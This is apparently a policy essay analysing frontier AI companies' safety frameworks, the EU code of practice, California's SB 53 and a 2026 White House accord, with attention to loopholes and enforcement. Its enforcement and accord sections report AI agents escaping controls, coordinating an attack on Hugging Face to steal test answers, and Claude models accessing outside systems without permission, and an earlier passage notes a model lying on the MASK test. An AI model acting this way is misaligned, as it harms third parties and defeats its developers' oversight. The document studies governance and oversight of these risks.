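The July 2026 text was the ninth version of Anthropic's policy and the fifth that year. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand. Some changes have tightened the policy and others have loosened it. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to approve outside reviewers. In July Anthropic, citing the sensitivity of some information, replaced its promise to share the complete risk reports with all regular staff with a guarantee that at least 200 employees would receive them.

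Anthropic revised some of its rules after missing them. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses in its safety framework's first year. One set of tests was three days late under a rule that required testing every three months, and some tests weren't designed to show the required safety margin. The new version of the framework extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet measure the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and most companies haven't published such a list of lapses. But a company that can rewrite a rule after missing it can end the breach without meeting the original requirement.

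On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop, eight days before announcing that it was activating ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The change excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument before it had a model that needed the standard.

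OpenAI's rules aren't permanent either. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. On August 7, 2026, it determined that Astra might have reached that level, and eleven days later it still described the update as something it would do. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. In April 2025, it had also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules would address it.

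Anthropic gave reasons for its changes, but Stelling and colleagues found that two other companies weakened commitments without clear justification when they revised their frameworks during the study. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI research at, for example, twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating" compared with historical rates, which is much harder to check. xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' internal practices might not have changed, or might even have improved.

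### How the frameworks score

The same study scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

The 54 percent matters more than the low scores because AI companies can't easily call a commitment impossible when a competitor has already made it. They can more reasonably defend the low scores by answering that aviation had decades to develop its methods. The gap was widest in governance, such as having a risk officer or an internal audit, where the combined best was 75 percent and the median 20 percent. Those practices are old and well understood, so companies can adopt them without new science.

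Companies other than the five leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. One of these companies, the Emirati firm G42, scored 38 percent on governance, compared with Google DeepMind's 12 percent. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can publish ambitious promises more easily when it is under less pressure to carry them out. The scores measure the companies' written promises, not their conduct. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, which appeared while the researchers were finishing the paper.

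None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so all scored zero on that criterion. Anthropic's new policy partly addresses this by allowing reviewers of its risk reports to publish criticism that contains no confidential information.

### Disputed readings

A company can also avoid a duty by reading the text narrowly rather than changing it. Gallagher describes three such cases, drawing partly on records kept by the Midas Project.

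In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated High for cyberattack capability. Critics said this rating required safeguards to stop the model from acting against its developers' wishes. OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, thought the wording was clear.

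The framework's chapter on safeguards gives OpenAI some support. It treats malicious users and misaligned models as separate dangers, and it lists a model's inability to carry out tasks on its own as one argument that a misaligned model is safe. But OpenAI would need evidence for that argument, and by Gallagher's account it said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. The framework also lists long-range autonomy as a subject that needs more research. OpenAI therefore made a safeguard depend on a capability it couldn't reliably measure, and proceeded as though the capability was absent.

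The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. That gap may overstate the update's effect, since it isn't a comparison with the previous Deep Think. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which did not address whether performance had materially increased. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

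The xAI case looks clearest. In August 2025 the company set a limit against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for programming. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with models that write and run code. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. xAI also had another way to avoid the limit, because its framework introduces its numerical thresholds as ones the company "may utilize".

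A rival with the same model would presumably have wanted the same reading, and each company might have accepted it from the other, so the substitution test doesn't settle these cases. The more serious problem is that the company with a product to release also decides what its rule means. At OpenAI, the company's own Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it's unclear whether the framework covers a model.

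In Gallagher's account, none of the three companies cited a rival's weaker safeguards to defend its release. That fits Rosendorff and Milner's theory that how often parties use an escape clause depends on how burdensome it is to use. Calling a sentence ambiguous was easier for OpenAI than using its competitor clause, which would have required it to investigate another company's model, announce that it was lowering its own safeguards, and share information showing that they were still stronger than the other company's.

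## The EU code of practice and California's law: self-written rules with a regulator behind them

A company that writes, interprets and revises its own safety framework is accountable to nobody else unless a law requires it. Two such laws now apply to the leading AI developers. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that companies can sign to show they are obeying the Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still write many of their own rules under both laws, but a public authority can act when they break those rules.

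### A code that outsiders drafted

The AI Act covers every company that provides a general-purpose AI model, one that people can use for many tasks. All providers must document their models and have a copyright policy. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so the code supplies it in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

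Thirteen independent experts drew up the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Model providers had their own channel for commenting on the drafts, and academics and civil society groups commented too. Although no company wrote the code, the providers still had a good deal of influence, because only they could sign it and it would be useless if none of them did.

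At least one change between drafts made the providers' work easier. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers had to assess. By the third, in March 2025, it had moved to a list of risks that they only had to consider. The final code names four risks that they must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The change reduced the duty for all providers equally and didn't exempt any particular one. So many people commented that the drafts alone don't show who requested it.

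### Signing, half-signing and refusing

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories, so a few names have apparently come off the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list either.

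The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, whether or not a company has signed the code. A company that hasn't signed has to prove by some other means that it complies, and xAI has to do so for transparency and copyright. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, says they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

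This changes the calculation in the five-firm model, where the firm outside the code did best because it avoided the whole cost of restraint. Suppose that obeying the AI Act costs a company 3 whether or not it signs, that the code demands extras costing 0.5, and that signing saves 1 in legal work and uncertainty. Signing then leaves the company 0.5 better off. A company that expects the extras to cost 2 will refuse, and Meta gave roughly that reason. Refusing saves it only the cost of the extras, because it still has to spend the 3. The arrangement does put pressure on companies to sign, as the Commission intended, but the American government exaggerates when it complains that they are forced to.

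xAI's half-signature looks like a company choosing its own scope clause. It isn't self-exemption, since xAI still has the underlying duties and any other provider could have made the same choice.

### Lighter duties for small firms and familiar models

The European threshold for systemic risk depends mainly on the model. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis comparing the two laws, gives the default threshold as 10^25 calculations in training, although the regulator can also consider other measures, such as how many businesses use the model. A small company is therefore covered if its model poses systemic risk. The Act's preamble asks for simpler ways for small firms to comply, but their duties stay the same.

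The code also makes an allowance for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, includes one use of this allowance. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the risk report on each of its most capable models, and it treats an update as unnecessary if the model qualifies.

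That is a sensible way to treat a cheaper version of an existing model. As with Alder's fireproof battery, the lighter duty depends on the product's risk, not on who makes it. An established developer will presumably use the allowance more often than a newcomer, though, because it has more assessed models to compare with. Small differences could also add up if a company compared each model only with the one before it. If ten successive models were each 2 percent riskier than the last, a gap too small for most tests to detect, risk would rise by 22 percent. A fixed baseline would help here too.

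### How California's bill changed

In California it is easier to see who wanted what. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53 put some of their recommendations into law in September 2025. The committee's analysis lists the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns", including these:

| | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
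|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue above which a developer counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers are covered | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| Assessments of risk from models used inside the company | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
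| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

The registered opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while Anthropic supported the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise reported that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Most of these changes helped all large developers equally. Of these, removing the audits matters most for enforcement, because it left the state without a regular way to learn whether a company follows its framework.

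One of the law's added exemptions covers risks from information that people can already find in much the same form, but only if they can find it in "a source other than a foundation model". A company therefore can't claim the exemption just by showing that a rival's chatbot already gives out the same information. The competitor clauses in some companies' own frameworks have no such limit.

### Who counts as a large developer

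*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
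| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments, and say how far outsiders took part | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Fine under the law's penalty clause | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

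As the last row shows, a smaller developer that conceals a serious incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause covers only large developers, so the state would have to use another law to fine it.

Both thresholds are harder to avoid than the one in the battery code, where Alder stayed under a sales limit by splitting its product range into eight models. The computation total includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, and the revenue total includes affiliated companies.

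### Do the thresholds favor the leaders?

Anthropic backed a law that puts its heaviest duties on companies like Anthropic and spares smaller ones. The obligations are asymmetric, but they burden one of the law's main supporters, which is the reverse of self-exemption. In its letter to the committee, Anthropic partly explained its support by saying that the law would formalize practices that it and several competitors already followed, and would keep competition from pushing companies to "dial back" their safety programs. The rational-choice theories predict that a firm that already meets a standard will want it made compulsory. They would also predict that the firm wants the rule to bind everyone, but Anthropic didn't ask for that. Perhaps it didn't see small companies as serious competitors, or thought that exempting them would help the bill pass.

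Its stated reason was that smaller companies "are less likely to develop powerful models". That is true in general, but any company above the calculation threshold has already developed a powerful model or is training one. The revenue test therefore separates developers by what they can afford rather than by how dangerous their models are. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet could train the world's most capable model without having to publish a framework. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would have covered many such laboratories, because it suggested a threshold of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in yearly capital spending.

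Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, raised a similar objection, writing to the committee that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model. The governor's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's properties. The legislature partly conceded the point in the law's opening findings, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

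A size threshold can also help the largest companies, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Suppose writing a framework, testing against it and paying lawyers costs $5 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $600 million and 0.025 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. The exemption protects the smallest developers from this disadvantage but not those just above the threshold, which are the most likely to become serious rivals.

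I doubt that this

 cost keeps many companies out, however. SB 1047 used the same calculation threshold and applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Next to a bill of that size, $5 million is a modest addition. Fixed costs would matter more if the law required expensive audits, or if fifty states each demanded a different framework.

### A reason to promise less

SB 53 prescribes the topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, in an interview for *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company must then follow the rules it publishes. Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines, and each promise beyond the minimum gives them another possible reason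 to do so.

Suppose a company is considering promising that outside experts will test every new model, and expects that breaking the promise at a busy time would save it $3 million by avoiding delays. With a fine of $1 million and an even chance that the state finds out, the expected fine is $500,000, too little to make the company keep its promise. With the earlier bill's maximum of $10 million, the expected fine would be $5 million, so the company would save money by keeping the promise. But larger fines also give a company that foresees such delays more reason not to make the promise at all, unless the law sets minimum commitments.

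But an enforceable promise is arguably worth more than a voluntary one to a company that intends to keep it, because customers and governments have more reason to believe it. A careful developer could stand out by putting its strictest commitments in the document that the state can enforce. So far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done this.

Both companies keep two documents. Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the legal document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. The Midas Project, which runs the site that published Gallagher's article, campaigns on these issues and supported SB 53, so it isn't a neutral judge. Anthropic explains that the voluntary policy describes best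 practice, even where that goes beyond or differs from what regulators require.

OpenAI's case fits the incentive more closely. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused it of breaking both SB 53 and its own Preparedness Framework. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. Since then, breaking the Preparedness Framework has presumably not in itself violated the law. OpenAI says it designed the new document to meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further.

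There are innocent reasons for having two documents. OpenAI also needed a public summary of its safety framework for the EU code, and its older framework uses different definitions and doesn't depend on legal thresholds for computing power. The voluntary document is also partly subject to the law. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A company that told the public it followed its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could be breaking the law.

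Critics of Anthropic may also overestimate what it gained by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its legal framework. Gallagher presents the February 2026 rewrite of the policy as a kind of failure that current laws can't address. But even if the policy had been Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have allowed the company to weaken it, provided that it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic published its reasons anyway. By keeping the policy voluntary, it avoided the risk of a lawsuit for breaking the old rules before it changed them.

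### What the minimum content rules do

SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, protection of model weights and risks from the company's own use of its models. This requirement is the usual reply to the worry about thin promises, but a framework only has to describe how the company "approaches" each topic. A company can therefore address a topic without promising anything, as OpenAI does when it begins its section on outside experts with "We may solicit and obtain input".

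The requirements have still made OpenAI write about two dangers that its Preparedness Framework leaves out. That framework no longer covers persuasion, and according to the Midas Project it doesn't assess loss of control either. The Frontier Governance Framework covers both, because SB 53 counts a model that evades its developer's control as a catastrophic risk and the European code requires companies to assess harmful manipulation.

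OpenAI's text is tentative. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and defines no separate tiers for it. It has three tiers for loss of control but warns that most of that scheme may change substantially. The document contains one firm rule, that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The document also doesn't specify which safeguards go with which tier.

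Commentators disagree about whether legislators should demand more. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers SB 53's openness arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standards. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Gallagher would rather copy accounting, where a nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. The European code partly resembles this model, since experts from outside the companies wrote the common text.

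Some people who advised on these laws have since joined the companies. Ball, who advised on *Trust but Verify*, now works at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the three leaders of the governor's expert group, is now at Anthropic. Both made their arguments before they moved, so the moves don't discredit those arguments. But few people understand both the technology and the law, and a state that relies on their advice is competing with the developers to hire them.

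### Enforcement so far

California's law, SB 53, had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board they could use to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting under the law.

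The law's definitions help explain that answer. Most kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, and even then the incident must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Amendments made for the bill's opponents had narrowed some of these categories to events that cause actual harm, which may be why a large cyberattack without casualties fell outside them. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

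OpenAI had opposed the law, but later that month it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attack may have changed the company's mind. It may also have made stricter rules look likely, which would have given OpenAI good reason to help shape them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the rest of the industry. On July 30, Anthropic had reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, and Bonta said his team was looking "very closely" at both companies (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

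In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigations. The state still has to prove these allegations.

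The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so the state could still use SB 53. This choice of laws affects the incentive to promise less, because a company can't avoid a nuisance claim by publishing a framework with fewer commitments. The claim that OpenAI misled the public, however, depends on what the company had said.

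In September, the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, pointing out that it had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the risk tiers described in its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI told Forlini that it was confident it had complied and that it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework.

The accusation is stronger for loss of control than for manipulation. In its framework, OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", the same sort of phrase that let Alder decide it didn't need an outside laboratory. OpenAI had also said that its method for manipulation was still at an early stage. But it wrote that it "currently" estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of such assessments and their results when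 it releases a model. If OpenAI did that work for Astra, the summary should be public, and if it didn't, it apparently departed from its own framework.

A $1 million fine would hardly hurt a company as large as Anthropic. Gallagher reported in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, and $1 million is 0.005 percent of that. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, before the governor negotiated changes. From August 2026, the AI Act, as adopted, lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. With revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

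SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. Companies only have to report incidents that meet the legal definition, and the office may choose whether to review reports from the public. The first summary could therefore leave out the attack on Hugging Face.

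## The 2026 White House framework and accord: who is covered and who checks

California law lets the state sue a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety rules. The federal government had no such law in 2026 and relied on two voluntary arrangements with the leading companies. In August it presented them with a framework for testing new models before release. On September 29, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a short accord on how each company should check its own safety controls.

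### An unpublished framework

Biden's order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, included a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, and the government may classify the benchmarks used to decide.

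On August 4, officials went through the resulting framework with a few companies at the White House. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. The companies agreed to the framework, and the administration kept the text private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main terms from sources and other press reports:

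- The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk.
- A developer can hand such a model to the government for up to 30 days before release, in as nearly finished a form as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration review it, with no single agency in charge.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees can use it only to a limited extent.
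- Unnamed "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models.

A person familiar with the meeting told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. It is also unclear whether the 30 days are a maximum or a minimum, because SiliconANGLE reported that companies would give the government access at least 30 days before release. A minimum would protect the government from a rushed review, whereas a maximum would protect developers from a long delay.

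The limit on employees' access could matter as much as the delay. Companies use unreleased models in their own work, and Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for governing AI overlooked this. But the framework applies to nearly finished models, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved experimental ones.

None of these reports describes what officials can do if they find a model dangerous. Since the framework is voluntary, a company could presumably release the model anyway or never submit it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears the opposite, that private reviews will become a "de facto licensing regime". Either could happen, depending on how much a company sells to the government, because a major supplier can hardly ignore officials' objections.

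The government has decent reasons for keeping part of the framework secret. If it published the score at which a model becomes "covered", a developer could aim just below it, as Alder did with the sales limit in the battery code. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability might also help attackers. Neither reason applies to the length of the review or the names of the trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to SiliconANGLE. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question.

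Secrecy also prevents outsiders from looking for exemptions. If they learn that a company released a model without a review, they can't tell whether the company broke its promise, used a loophole in the definitions, or never had to submit the model.

### Leaving out open-weight models

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nolan reports two views of how this affects the companies that make them. One is that it helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles than the leaders. The other is that it hurts them, because customers may prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Even companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could volunteer a model for review.

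Both views can be right, depending on a developer's customers. Suppose a model sells steadily for twelve months before a newer one replaces it, and a review would delay its release by one month. The review costs the developer a twelfth of the model's sales, or about 8 percent, so exclusion is a benefit only if fewer than 8 percent of customers leave for a reviewed competitor. If the model lasts only six months, the delay costs a sixth of its sales and the threshold rises to about 17 percent. A company whose customers are hobbyists and startups would probably be glad of the exclusion, while one that sells to banks and hospitals might lose more sales than it gained by avoiding the delay.

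Risk is a poor justification for excluding open models. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model after release but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model. According to Nolan, the exclusion also leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But Chinese companies would be unlikely to hand unreleased models to the NSA under a voluntary arrangement, which weakens this objection.

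Meta and Nvidia attended the August meeting and have both published open-weight models, so the exclusion could benefit them. Nothing public shows that either company asked for it. The companies with the most advanced closed models agreed to terms that apply to them and spare many of their competitors, which is the reverse of self-exemption if the review is a burden. But if government approval attracts customers, they accepted a light duty and gained an advantage over developers who had no say. Nolan found that smaller and open-source laboratories were worried about this outcome.

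### The accord's four layers

The September accord is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the administration also calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social, so outsiders could read it, unlike the August framework.

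webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and audits". The table combines that text with the summary in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

| Layer | Its job | Who chooses the people | Who gets their reports | What follows a failure |
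|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking | The company | The board committee | The company fixes the problem |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work | The company | The board committee | The team sees that the company fixes the problem |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Check independently that the controls work | Apparently the company | The board committee | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
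| Independent board committee | Oversee the other three | The company's board | Nobody named | Nothing specified |

Every report ultimately goes to the company's own directors. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies apparently don't have to publish the findings. Trump told reporters that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but he didn't name any members. He may have meant the companies' own board committees.

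The committee's power to restrain a chief executive depends on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so even formally independent directors owe him their seats. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the directors, which gives those directors somewhat more freedom from management, but the accord treats both arrangements alike.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as summarized in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An internal team like the one in the accord's second layer might have given the same warnings and been dismissed too. The executives would have had more trouble ignoring its reports if they had also gone to independent directors.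 The fourth layer could therefore make a difference even without publication, provided that the directors understand the reports and are willing to overrule management.

The outside auditor's instructions have a serious weakness. The auditor must assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to stop 60 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter does so, the auditor can report success even though 40 percent of those requests get through. Outside certification of the American chemical makers had the same weakness.

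The first layer has one stricter sentence, which requires companies to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ...". This is a result that outsiders can sometimes check, because the owner of a hacked system may notice. Mascellino connects the sentence to recent incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. All three companies would have broken this promise had they made it a few months earlier, so by signing it they weren't simply promising what they already did.

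### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that usually acts against companies for deceiving consumers.

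"Morally binding" may slightly understate the legal position. A company that falsely tells customers it has independent audits could face a consumer protection claim even if the accord itself is unenforceable. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes a claim that the company misled the public. Such a claim would be easy to make against a company that never hired an auditor, but much harder if the auditor was merely lenient.

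Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" and a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump made a practical argument, that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. That is true, but it is also a reason to give outsiders more access. Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

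The list of signatories supports Zuckerberg's argument. Meta had refused to sign the European code of practice. xAI had signed only one chapter and had dropped an earlier promise to let outsiders test its safeguards. Both have now promised outside evaluation. The accord also improves on the 2023 White House commitments in one respect. Those commitments were to last only until a law on the same subjects came into force. The 2026 signatories promised to keep their controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required", so a weak law wouldn't release them.

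But the text that brought in the reluctant companies has no deadline, no minimum standard for auditors and no penalty. In the Magdeburg experiment, a lowest-proposal rule likewise produced broad but undemanding agreements. Alex Pascal, who runs a research center on the internet and society at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. The rational-choice theories partly support this view, since firms have little reason to write strong penalties into a code that mainly protects other people.

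The signatories also disagree about what the accord is for. According to Basu, Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If most people share Sacks's view, the accord could reduce demand for a law, as the voluntary programs did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. In September there was little immediate prospect of a law. Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the proposals in an earlier congressional report were "obsolete" and consensus was "elusive".

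The accord also gives its signatories a role in writing later rules. They agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and they acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law. If Congress eventually copies the industry's standards, six companies will have written the text. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have their own safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any developer outside the United States. They may later have to follow rules that suit the signatories' products. The standards don't exist yet, so they contain no self-exemption, but drafting them would be the easiest point at which to introduce one.

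### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted another agreement. The French presidency published it on November 9 as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Governments signed as well as companies, but the published lists differ:

| Source | Governments | Companies |
|---|---|---|
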